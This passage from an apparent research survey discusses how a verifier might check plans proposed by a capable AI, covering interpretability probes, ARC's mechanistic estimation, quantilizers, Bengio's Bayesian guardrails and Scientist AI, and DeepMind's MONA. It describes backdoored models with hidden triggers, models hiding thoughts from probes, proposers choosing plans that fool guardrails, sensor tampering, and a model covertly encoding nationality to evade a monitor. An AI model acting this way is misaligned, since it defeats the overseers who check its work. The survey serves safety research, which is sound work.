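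Cammarata warns against relying too much on the 90 percent figure, which depends on how one treats weak activity and on what counts as one job. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), adds evidence from a single model. It kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the parts of the model in use at each step, and the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, while the number of neurons needed for each word or word fragment rose about twentyfold.

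Other researchers are more sceptical. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because someone can know what a neuron responds to without knowing what thousands of neurons compute together. The verifier needs the joint result, because it wants to know whether the proposer expects the tank to burst, and there may be no single neuron that represents that expectation.

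Alfour warned Christiano that a model trained to avoid a forbidden thought may learn to represent it in a form that these tools cannot detect. Christiano agreed that this could happen, but he did not find such training appealing and thought researchers could test for the problem in advance. The accelerator's verifier would therefore do better to keep its probes out of the proposer's training, and to check after training that they still detect secrets planted as a test.

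### Harm the proposer never thinks about

Wentworth objects that even a perfect reading of the proposer's thoughts could miss a disaster. The Hawaii chaff flower died out because people built things where it grew. Reading the builders' minds would have revealed plans for buildings and probably nothing about flowers. Similarly, an AI might kill people as a side effect of some large project without thinking about killing them. To notice the danger, the overseer would have to predict the project's consequences on its own, but it was reading the AI's mind to avoid having to do that.

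The accelerator's proposer might choose a coolant that poisons the groundwater, because nothing in its task mentions groundwater. A probe for deception would not catch this, since the proposer would not be deceiving anyone.

People could ask the proposer whether they will be happy with the result of its plan. A system able to design the machine could probably answer correctly, so a false answer would probably be a deliberate deception, which interpretability tools could look for. Wentworth objects that this assumes the system consults its own model of the world to answer questions. A language model might instead produce the kind of text that usually follows such a question. An inspector would then correctly report that it was not trying to deceive anyone, and people would trust an answer unrelated to the plan. This is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge again, and Wentworth agrees that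 people would use a good solution if they had one.

With such a solution, asking could reveal more than the proposer had already thought about. Some software computes a value only when it is requested, and a planner could work the same way. It could hold all the facts about the coolant and the local geology but not combine them until asked about the groundwater. Asking could therefore expose effects that the proposer knows about and disregards, as well as effects it has neglected to work out, but not effects it is unable to foresee.

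Some critics doubt that a dangerous AI could avoid thinking about people. They argue that its plans have to survive human attempts to stop them, so it must consider what people will notice and how they will react. A proposer that needs approval seems likely to do this for the parts of a plan that an approver would object to. Wentworth points out that it need not do so for the rest. Most people never consider a murder spree when planning their day, because they leave such options out of their search from the start. A proposer might likewise leave out everything that people obviously punish but still consider harmful actions that people would not notice, and it would have no reason to think about hiding those.

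The verifier still has to choose its questions. Asking whether people will be happy with the result misses any harm they would never notice or connect with the plan. Wentworth compares them to bears whose valley is flooded by a new dam and who never learn that the dam is to blame. One suggested remedy is to reward a second system for any criticism that makes people unhappy with the plan. This brings back the difficulties of debate, including critics who can make a good plan look bad.

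The verifier can avoid part of this problem by asking about quantities instead of approval. It doesn't need to know how the accelerator might poison the groundwater to ask what the groundwater will contain in ten years. It can ask the same about the air, the temperature of the tank and the radiation at the fence, and refuse the plan if any prediction falls outside a safe range. The proposer can also predict these quantities for smaller, harmless machines that people can build and measure. Accurate predictions would show that it can predict such things and is willing to report them when the stakes are low. People still choose the quantities, so the verifier would miss a harm that affects none of them.

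## Estimating an outcome without running the computation

Proofs, questions, debates and probes all use work the proposer has already done. A verifier can also try to estimate the outcome itself by assigning a probability to the result of a calculation it cannot finish.

People informally estimate the results of computations they haven't run. Nobody has computed the digit of π in position 10¹⁰⁰, but a sensible person would give it a 10 percent chance of being a 7. This estimate breaks the usual rules of probability, under which every logical truth has a probability of 1. The definition of π already fixes the digit, so a reasoner who followed those rules would have to know it.

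### A market in unproved statements

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *Logical Induction*, which describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it gets more time. The algorithm works like a betting market in which the traders are computer programs that must run reasonably fast. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement turns out to be true, and the share's price is the statement's probability. Each day the algorithm sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

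Under this condition, the market learns to forecast computations that it has no time to run. Suppose a fast program can list an endless series of provable statements whose proofs get longer and longer. If the market kept underpricing these statements, a trader could get rich by buying each one as it appeared. The price of the *n*th statement on day *n* therefore approaches one dollar, even if its proof would take far more than *n* days to find. Similarly, if no fast program can find a pattern in certain remote digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches ten cents.

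But the guarantee holds only in the limit. A market could price its first trillion statements at random and still meet the definition, because a finite number of mistakes gives no trader unlimited profits. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Someone deciding about one accelerator must judge a single statement by a deadline, and cannot wait for the market's prices to become accurate over a long series of similar machines. Logical induction shows that probabilities for unfinished calculations can make sense, but it does not provide a trustworthy probability for an urgent plan.

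### What sampling costs

The ordinary way to estimate how often a system fails is to run it many times. By the formula given earlier for spot checks, a verifier that wants to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below some limit *p* needs *n* clean runs, where

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

A limit of one in a million requires about three million runs. The accelerator's verifier can complete only about a third of them, even when each run takes a single step. If each run is a full simulation of a plan, it cannot complete even one.

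Sampling is weaker still when the system being tested can recognise a test. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes an AI that checks with every input whether it is 2032 yet, behaves well if it isn't, and does something completely different if it is. A tester can forge newspapers from 2032, but the AI will probably notice details that don't fit. In a harder, cryptographic version, the AI misbehaves only when a one-way function of its input begins with a long string of zeros, and nobody knows a quick way to find such an input.

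Hilton suggests that the tester doesn't have to find a document that would convince the AI. The tester could instead describe a range of documents, with random values for the president's name and other details, so that some document in the range would convince the AI. The tester would then estimate how often the AI would misbehave across that range. Suppose that three neurons inside the AI each detect one detail and that the AI misbehaves only if all three fire. An estimator that uses this structure can work out the chance of misbehaviour even if nobody finds a document that triggers it.

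Estimating the probability of each part of an outcome can take far fewer samples than waiting for the whole outcome to occur. In an example from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so seeing the catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Estimating each condition separately and multiplying the results takes about three million samples.

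### The presumption of independence

The multiplication is valid only if the three conditions are unrelated. ARC presumes that quantities are unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise, which it calls the *presumption of independence*. Unlike a proof, an estimate made this way may have to be revised when someone offers a new argument.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* uses prime factors to illustrate how this kind of estimate differs from sampling. Each whole number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 10 = 2 × 5 scores +1 and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 scores −1. The task is to estimate the average score of the numbers from 1 to 2³⁰ (about a billion).

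Suppose someone checks 1,000 of these numbers at random and their scores add up to 20. Sampling gives an estimate of 20/1,000 = 0.02, which assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. ARC's method starts instead from two presumptions: that +1 and −1 are equally common, and that one number's score tells you nothing about another's. The 1,000 checked scores are then evidence only about themselves, and the estimate is

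$$\frac{20}{2^{30}} \approx 0.00000002.$$

If the scores behave like coin tosses, the true average is typically within about 1/2¹⁵, or 0.00003, of zero. The typical error of the sampling estimate is 1/√1,000, or about 0.03, a thousand times larger.

Mathematicians proved long ago that the two scores balance in the long run. When ARC wrote, no one had proved that the scores were independent, though ARC noted that this would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. In November 2026, Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of that hypothesis. The proof implies that in the long run the total of the scores grows hardly any faster than a total of coin tosses would.

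In general, though, the presumptions can be badly wrong. ARC's answer is the *no-coincidence principle*, a name from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. It holds that whenever a computation behaves in a way that would be very unlikely under a simple estimate, there is a structural reason. An estimator given this reason as advice can correct its estimate.

ARC gives the example of a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 for 49 percent of inputs, when a simple estimate gives 50 percent. Detecting the difference would take about 10,000 samples. The difference may arise because several parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, which makes their outputs correlated, and advice to the estimator can include this fact. Or perhaps only the first 10 bits affect the output, and just under half of their 1,024 combinations give a 1. The advice then only needs to include the fact that the other 90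 bits don't matter, because the estimator can run the 1,024 combinations itself.

The principle is a conjecture. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, pointed to the Hadamard conjecture as a difficult test case. It states that for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected this to be true, but Matolcsi and his colleagues could not find a simple argument for it.

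### Doing at least as well as sampling

ARC turned these ideas into a target that it can test. The *matching sampling principle* holds that a mechanistic estimate, given the right advice, can be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. Let *M* be a network with weights *θ*. It takes a question *c* and a random input *x*. The estimator *G* also receives advice *π*, which may be about as long as the weights, and has time for about 1/*ε*² runs of the network. The principle requires that

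$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x M_\theta(c,x)\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x M_\theta(c,x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging 1/*ε*² samples. The questions in the inequality are random because otherwise the advice could contain the answer.

The estimator must also be *mechanistic*, a term ARC has not managed to define formally. ARC's working rule is that the estimator must never generalise from behaviour it has examined to behaviour it hasn't. If a network returns 1 on a hundred inputs, the estimator may not conclude that the network usually returns 1 unless it is given advice that explains why. The advice may be as large and as incomprehensible to people as the network, because an algorithm reads it.

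A method that only matches sampling would not help a verifier much where sampling is hopeless. ARC expects that a method good enough to match sampling in the least favourable cases will do far better on highly structured computations, such as trained networks. This is still a hope, and the best evidence so far comes from networks with no structure.

### One step by hand

Neural networks repeat two operations. They add up numbers with various weights, and they pass each total through a simple function. A common choice is the *rectifier*, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others alone. Suppose the input *Z* to a rectifier has a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The mean of the output is

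$$\int_0^\infty z\,\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dz = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.40.$$

This takes one line of calculus and no samples. Estimating it by sampling would require about 341,000 samples to get the typical error down to 0.001.

At the next layer, an estimator has to track more than means. Suppose one rectifier receives *Z* and a second receives −*Z*, so that only one is active at a time. A neuron in the next layer adds their outputs, subtracts the combined mean of 0.80 and rectifies the result. The estimator can approximate this neuron's mean output by treating the total as Gaussian and calculating its variance. Each rectifier's output has a variance of 0.34, so if the two were independent, the total would have a variance of 0.68 and the neuron's mean output would be 0.33. But the outputs have a covariance of −0.16, which reduces the total's variance to 0.36 and the estimate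 to 0.240. The true value is 0.241, and the estimate differs slightly because the total is not exactly Gaussian.

### Random networks

Statisticians call these summary quantities *cumulants*. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order describe how a distribution departs from a Gaussian, and they are all zero if it is one. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, carry cumulants through a whole network:

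1. They start with the cumulants of the inputs, which are independent standard Gaussians.
2. At each weighted sum, they compute the new cumulants from the old ones by multiplying by the weights.
3. At each rectifier, they approximate the new cumulants with a series and drop the terms above a chosen order.
4. They repeat this for every layer and report the mean of the output.

An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network of this kind. The method estimates a particular network's average output from its weights. Wu and colleagues measure the error over many networks with random weights. For a network with *n* neurons in each layer and a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/*ε*² to reach a mean squared error of *ε*². The best version of the new method takes time proportional to *n*/*ε*², which is *n* times less, if *ε*² is at most about 1/*n*². The proof covers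 rectifier-like functions only if they are polynomials, but the experiments used ordinary rectifiers.

In a network with 4 hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the method beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. With 2 hidden layers, it beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000. With 8, it did worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to fourth order, though the theory predicts that it would beat sampling again in a wider network.

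The results for rare events matter most to a verifier. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a neuron's input exceeds a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. With that many samples, guessing zero is more accurate than sampling once the event's probability is below about one in 5,700. Their method's error stayed under 30 percent for probabilities 100 times smaller than that, and it beat every alternative tested until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller, or about one in 57 million.

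The guarantees apply only to networks with random weights, not to trained ones, because training gives a network structure that breaks the presumption of independence. Perhaps for this reason, when Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another one, the training worked but was slightly less efficient than the usual method.

Depth is a problem even in untrained networks. In 2026, ARC ran a public contest to estimate the average outputs of random networks with 256 neurons in each of 32 layers. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods in the first phase tended to be variations on sampling. The organisers then switched to networks with 1,024 neurons in each of 16 layers, to give cumulant methods a better chance. A participant's survey of the published entries, *A technique census of Phase 1*, reports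 that ARC's third-order method was 46 times better than sampling at 4 layers but only 1.3 times better at 32. The leading entrants had published nothing, so the survey may have missed the best ideas.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* also develops estimates of this kind for random logical formulas. Estimating how many settings satisfy such a formula is very similar to estimating how many of the accelerator's 2⁴⁰ cases are disastrous, although engineers don't design accelerators at random.

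### Rare outputs of trained language models

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested other methods on three small language models trained on real text, with one, two and four layers. The methods had to estimate how often a model would rank a given word or word fragment first as the continuation of a random input. Parulekar and Liu chose words and fragments for which the true probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. An earlier project had measured those probabilities by running each model about four billion times per type of input.

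They compared three approaches:

- **Searching for inputs.** *Importance sampling* looks for inputs that are likely to produce the rare output, then corrects for having favoured them. For the rarest outputs it often found none and gave an estimate of zero.
- **Recombining internal states.** This method records the model's activations on *n* inputs, splits each into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part. That gives *n*² artificial cases, but it assumes that the two parts are independent. It overestimated the probabilities, especially the smallest ones.
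- **Splitting a rare event into steps.** Parulekar and Liu's own method finds activations that bring the model somewhat closer to the rare output, then starts from those to find closer ones, and multiplies the chances. A one-in-a-billion event might become nine steps with a chance of one in ten each. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered, and a few were far too low.

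None of these methods is mechanistic in ARC's sense, because they all rely on samples. Which one is best depends on how harmful each kind of error is. When Parulekar and Liu treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method usually did best. When they penalised underestimates heavily, recombination did better. Someone approving an irreversible plan should probably prefer a method that tends to overestimate the danger, but not by so much that every plan looks dangerous.

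Hilton had reported in 2025 that importance sampling beat recombination on the same models. That result differs from Parulekar and Liu's partly because Hilton's comparison adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice, since the method is supposed to find them. Their own tests covered only single outputs of tiny models, which is far from estimating the chance that a capable AI sabotages a design.

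### Structure that someone has to find

A trained network contains structure that an estimator will miss without extra information. For example, a hidden trigger, such as the check for 2032, may be impossible to detect efficiently without information about it. ARC says it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on small examples would be a serious warning sign.

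In the worst case, nobody may be able to work out the finished network's structure. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from running it. If someone scrambled an AI's weights this way, no practical analysis of the weights would reveal more than running the AI would.

ARC plans to deal with this by running a second algorithm alongside the training, which would record each piece of structure as it forms and build up the advice step by step. ARC hopes that this would take about as much computation as the training itself, doubling the total. This works only if the verifier has access to the training from the start. A company that submits a finished AI, or a plan written by one, does not give its verifier that access. Matolcsi worried that even the developer might not have it, because companies often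 build new systems on top of a model they trained years earlier.

The verifier also has to trust the source of the advice, because ARC does not require the estimator to be able to check it. In ARC's example, a training process tries many networks and keeps one with an unusually high failure rate. The second algorithm can detect this but may have no short proof of it, so the estimator has to accept the advice without proof. That is acceptable if the verifier runs the second algorithm, but a proposer who supplies the advice could leave out the one piece of structure that matters. In the version of the principle where the estimator checks the advice, the estimator's allowed time is multiplied by the length of the network's weights, which ARC considers impractical.

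### Facts that have no explanation inside the network

Matolcsi's main criticism concerned facts that a model learns from data. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world that nothing inside the network explains, so an estimator must accept the pattern as a brute fact. But then someone might also accept "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" as a brute fact, which would make the exercise pointless. He saw no clear way to decide which patterns an estimator may accept without explanation.

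He also feared that the search for explanations would waste computation. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not learned a theory connecting them. A search that rewards good explanations might rediscover gravity, which the model never learned, and run out of computation before it found the model's deceptive reasoning. The search would also have to account for everything outside the model, including the internet and the people the model talks to.

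Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's view had changed. ARC now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone, and treats only facts about the data as given. For example, an estimator should be able to work out how much losing its queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning, and do so more accurately than by playing out the games. The estimator would prefer simple facts about the data, such as "Obama follows Barack". The claim "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the estimator should look for simpler facts that imply the good behaviour. The search would produce one body of advice, about as large as the model, without having to decide what deserves an explanation. The estimator would work out unimportant details when a question required them.

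Separating facts about data from facts about computation is a better answer to where to draw the line than ARC had before, but Christiano acknowledged that it makes the project look more ambitious. Nobody has yet tested the separation on a real model. ARC accepts that it must learn about the data by sampling, and argues that this is acceptable because training may have shaped a model to fool people, whereas nobody shaped the world to do so. That defence fails if a dishonest proposer supplies the data.

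Matolcsi put the chance that the ambitious plan would succeed at about zero. Christiano is only slightly more hopeful. He returned to run ARC in August 2026, and in *Returning to ARC* he gave it roughly a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to do so for models trained on real-world data, and to use the explanations to answer questions that sampling cannot. He thinks it very likely that good explanations exist, but more likely than not that finding one is much harder than training the network. If the project is going to fail, he sees a significant chance of learning so within 6 to 12 months. He still considers it the most promising single backup if current alignment methods fail, but a verifier who must decide this year cannot rely on it.

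### The proposer's behaviour and the plan's effects

Most of this research aims to estimate how an AI will behave. In ARC's basic scheme, a program called a catastrophe detector checks each of the AI's outputs, and the goal is to estimate the probability that the detector flags the output on a random input. That probability would help a verifier decide how far to trust a proposer in general, but not whether a particular accelerator is safe. For that, the detector would have to assess the design, which is the verifier's original problem, and ARC concedes that an AI smarter than the detector could find ways to fool it.

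ARC hopes that watching the training would help here as well. If an AI learned that a certain chemical makes refrigerators work better but destroys the ozone layer, this fact would be added to the estimator's advice at the same moment, and the estimated chance of catastrophe would reflect it. That would be major progress towards eliciting the AI's latent knowledge, but it would cover only what the AI learned in training, not what it later found out by running a simulation or an experiment.

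A verifier can also apply the same mathematics to a model of the plan's physical effects, without analysing the proposer. The accelerator's helium tank, for example, can absorb 100 megajoules and may burst in a quench if 36 or more of the 40 conditions are on. Over all 2⁴⁰ cases, the heat released if a quench occurs has a mean of 70 megajoules and a standard deviation of 6.3. If the verifier treats the total heat as Gaussian, it estimates that about 520,000 cases could burst the tank. That is about five times the true number, 102,091, because a Gaussian fits this distribution poorly so far from the mean. But the estimate takes only a few dozen additions and one lookup in a table of the Gaussian distribution, whereas a million random checks would have about a 9 percent chance of finding a single bad case.

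The probability of an accident depends on how often each case occurs, as well as on how many cases are bad. If every case were equally likely, a quench would burst the tank about once in 11 million times. But if operators run the machine near full power, so that each condition is on 90 percent of the time, the chance that 36 or more are on is 63 percent. The verifier therefore needs an estimate for the way people will use the machine, as well as one for the full range of settings.

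Like the earlier proof about the tank, such an estimate covers quenching only if somebody has put it in the model.

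## Limiting the harm when the plan stays opaque

A verifier that learns little about a plan can still limit the damage the plan does. It can restrict how hard anyone searches for a plan, refuse the plan if a plausible theory predicts harm, approve only steps whose purpose people can see, or try the plan out in small stages. These methods all give up some of the plan's possible benefit. Each also requires the verifier to know something in advance, such as which ordinary plans are safe or how much harm a single stage could do.

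### Picking from the best of a trusted range

Searching for the highest-scoring plan is dangerous if the score leaves out something that matters. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of an AI that tries to win money on the stock market and does not care whether it causes a crash. The announced paper, which Jessica Taylor presented in 2016, proposes a *quantilizer*, which limits the search. For the accelerator, it would work like this:

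1. The verifier chooses a trusted range of designs, such as those that experienced engineers would produce, and gives each design the probability that the engineers would produce it.
2. It ranks the designs by a score, such as expected scientific value.
3. It keeps the best-scoring fraction *q* of the range.
4. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

Let *γ(a)* be the probability of design *a* in the trusted range and *h(a)* the harm it would do, which is never negative. Discarding the rest of the range multiplies the probability of each remaining design by 1/*q*, so

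$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{chosen}}[h] = \sum_{a \in \text{top } q} \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,h(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_{a}\gamma(a)\,h(a).$$

Suppose one in a million of the engineers' designs would be disastrous, and the verifier picks one at random from the top-scoring thousandth. The chance of disaster is then at most 10⁻⁶/10⁻³ = 10⁻³, or one in a thousand, and it is that high only if every disastrous design is in the top thousandth. A search for the single best design has no such limit, because it will always pick a disastrous design if one has the top score.

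The main advantage of this method is that nobody has to define harm. The same bound covers a burst tank, poisoned groundwater and effects that nobody has imagined, as long as the engineers' designs rarely cause them. The verifier also doesn't have to rank every possible design. If it draws 1,000 designs at random and takes the best, no design is more than 1,000 times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single random draw, so the same bound applies.

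The bound fails if the trusted range is unsafe. If one in a thousand of the engineers' designs is disastrous, the bound rises to 1, which rules nothing out. Showing by sampling that the true figure is below one in a million would require roughly three million accelerators, and nobody has built that many. The method therefore suits familiar kinds of plan with a long safety record.

Repeated choices also weaken the protection. A thousand independent choices, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one. Choosing the parts of a single plan separately can be much worse. Suppose 40 quantilizers each choose one component of the accelerator from the best half of its range. No component becomes more than twice as likely, but a particular combination of all 40 can become 2⁴⁰ times as likely, or about a trillion times. A fatal combination that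 had one chance in a trillion could then become almost certain. The verifier should therefore apply the method to whole designs.

Even a safe range may not contain what the verifier wants. If only one in a trillion of the engineers' designs is as good as the proposer's accelerator, the verifier has to set *q* near 10⁻¹² to get one. The bound is then useless unless disasters in the range are much rarer than one in a trillion. A quantilizer is better suited to finding an unusually good ordinary plan than a revolutionary one.

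The verifier can check whether the method is failing by inspecting designs drawn from the range without selection. If one in a few thousand has a potentially disastrous fault, a *q* of one in a thousand gives almost no protection. If an AI generates the range by imitating engineers, the verifier should also check that its designs still resemble the engineers' own.

### Refusing when a plausible theory predicts harm

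When no trusted range exists, the verifier can consider several theories of how the world works and work out what each predicts. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to consulting a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging their forecasts could hide the correct one. Acting on the most pessimistic forecast is safe, but in a large committee somebody will object to nearly everything. As a compromise, the paper proposes using the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

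For example, the verifier might have three theories about the helium tank:

| Theory | Probability given the evidence | Chance that the tank bursts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing outside the model adds heat | 90 percent | One in a million |
| Magnets can quench, but the relief valves usually cope | 9 percent | 2 percent |
| Magnets can quench, and the valves are too slow | 1 percent | 50 percent |

The average chance of a burst, weighted by the theories' probabilities, is about 0.7 percent. A verifier with a limit of 1 percent would approve the design on that basis, but the cautious rule may refuse it:

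1. Rank the theories from most to least probable.
2. Keep each theory whose probability is at least a fraction *α* of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it.
3. Refuse the plan if any remaining theory puts the chance of harm above the limit.

Let *K* be the set of theories the rule keeps, *p* the probability the verifier gave the true theory before seeing any evidence, and *δ* the chance of failure it will accept. Bengio and colleagues prove that if *α* < *δp*, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

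$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \;\le\; \max_{i \in K}\, P(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory } i)$$

for every action at every time. If *p* is 10 percent and *δ* is 5 percent, *α* must be below 0.005. The rule then keeps all three theories, so the bound is 50 percent and the verifier refuses. Raising *α* to 0.05 would drop the third theory and lower the bound to 2 percent, but the guarantee would then hold with a probability of less than one half.

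The researchers tested the rule in a simple game. A player repeatedly chooses among ten actions with unknown average rewards, and the game ends in an explosion if a reward exceeds a threshold. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 turns. With a very small *α*, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but rewards were low. With *α* close to 1, it rarely intervened, and explosions were common. Values in between did about as well as averaging the theories. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was 10 percent per action, because 25 actions at that risk have a 93 percent chance of causing at least one.

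The method's advantage is that one plausible warning is enough to stop a plan, even if most of the evidence points the other way. It can also help when someone might tamper with the sensors. The theories "harm has occurred" and "the instruments have recorded harm" fit the evidence equally well as long as the instruments work. With a small enough *α*, the guardrail probably keeps both theories, so it can block a first act of tampering if tampering is harm under the first theory.

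But like a proof based on a set of world models, the bound gives no protection if the true theory is not among those considered. Minor incidents that happen more often than the bound allows suggest that it is missing. A guardrail can also be so cautious that it refuses nearly everything, and Bengio and colleagues list limiting this overcaution as an open problem.

### Scientist AI

No person could work through all the theories relevant to a real plan. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and others propose building an AI to do this. Their *Scientist AI* would have no goals of its own. It would generate theories that explain the available data and use them to estimate the probability of any statement. A verifier could ask it how likely a proposer's plan is to cause harm.

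Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in 2025 to develop the idea. The proposed AI differs from today's chatbots in two main ways. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training also never rewards the AI for what happens after it answers, which removes one reason to give answers that steer events.

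LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example of the guardrail. A user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The AI puts the chance at 55 percent, then estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm. It compares this with the risk of not answering, and withholds the answer because the increase in risk is too large.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous version of this AI. They prove that

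$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R.$$

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. The theorem is simple algebra, and its usefulness depends on both quantities being small. Nobody can calculate either directly, so the argument that they are small is informal.

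That argument concerns harms that require many coordinated errors. In one illustration, a chatbot can gradually damage the mental health of 100 people only if the guardrail misjudges 100 messages to each person. If one predictor in a hundred would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Harm at the accelerator may need only one wrong approval, which would have a chance of one in a hundred. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the safety case does not cover one-off honest mistakes, and overlooking quenching would be such a mistake.

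Answers that are each acceptable alone may also add up to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk allowance among the answers. A developer who wants a total risk below one in a thousand over 10,000 answers could let each answer add at most one in ten million.

No working Scientist AI exists to test yet. LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. Canada and Germany have committed up to $300 million in funding to LawZero. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

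### Can the proposer outwit the guardrail?

Many people object that a guardrail has to be as capable as the system it checks. Suppose a guardrail wrongly passes one dangerous plan in a million. That error rate is reassuring if the proposer ignores the guardrail when choosing plans. But a proposer that can predict the guardrail's verdicts and search through a million dangerous plans has a 63 percent chance of finding one that passes. The verifier sees only the submitted plan, not how many others the proposer discarded.

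LawZero seems to accept much of this objection. Weights & Biases' *Yoshua Bengio launches a non-profit 'LawZero'* describes LawZero's ultimate goal as guardrails at least as intelligent and capable as the models they monitor. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* offers two partial answers for a guardrail that falls short. First, the guardrail can estimate its own error and apply a stricter risk limit when it is unsure. For example, if the limit is 1 percent and the estimate is 0.5 percent, but the plausible range extends to 3 percent, it refuses. Second, it can spend extra time on a suspicious plan, generating explanations and examples to correct its estimate before deciding.

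These answers work best when the guardrail can detect that it doesn't understand a plan. A clever proposer would look for plans that the guardrail misjudges with confidence. The extra computation helps a guardrail that has plenty of it, but the accelerator's verifier has far less than the proposer. The guardrail has an advantage because it may refuse any plan it doesn't understand, while the proposer has to find one that passes. However, Ball and colleagues' result on external filters suggests that no weaker guardrail will be reliable against every proposer. If a proposer's plans keep getting risk estimates just below the limit, the proposer may be choosing them to pass.

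### Approving only steps that people can foresee

A developer can reduce the proposer's incentive to look for loopholes by changing how it learns. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training strengthens whatever sequence of actions earns the most reward in total, even if nobody understands why it works. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe an alternative from Google DeepMind called *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*. Let *rᵢ* be the reward for step *i*, and *Aᵢ* an overseer's judgement of how useful that step will be later. Then

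$$\text{ordinary training maximises } r_i + r_{i+1} + \cdots + r_T, \qquad \text{MONA maximises } r_i + A_i.$$

The procedure is as follows:

1. The agent proposes or takes one step.
2. The overseer predicts how much the step will help, without seeing what it leads to.
3. Training rewards the step for its immediate result and the overseer's prediction, and for nothing that happens later.

The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer. It gains nothing by taking an odd step that would let it cheat later, so the overseer doesn't have to recognise the cheating.

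The researchers compared the two methods on three tasks, giving both the same rewards. In one, a language model had to review loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. The model first rewrote each application, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model then decided from the rewritten text alone. By design, the right decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70 percent of the time and their nationality every time.

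With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. It then rejected the English applicant. The monitor barely penalized this, with average penalties below 0.002 out of 1. When the researchers switched only the nationalities, the model's score fell sharply. With MONA, the model scored about as high as it could without using nationality, and the switch made no difference.

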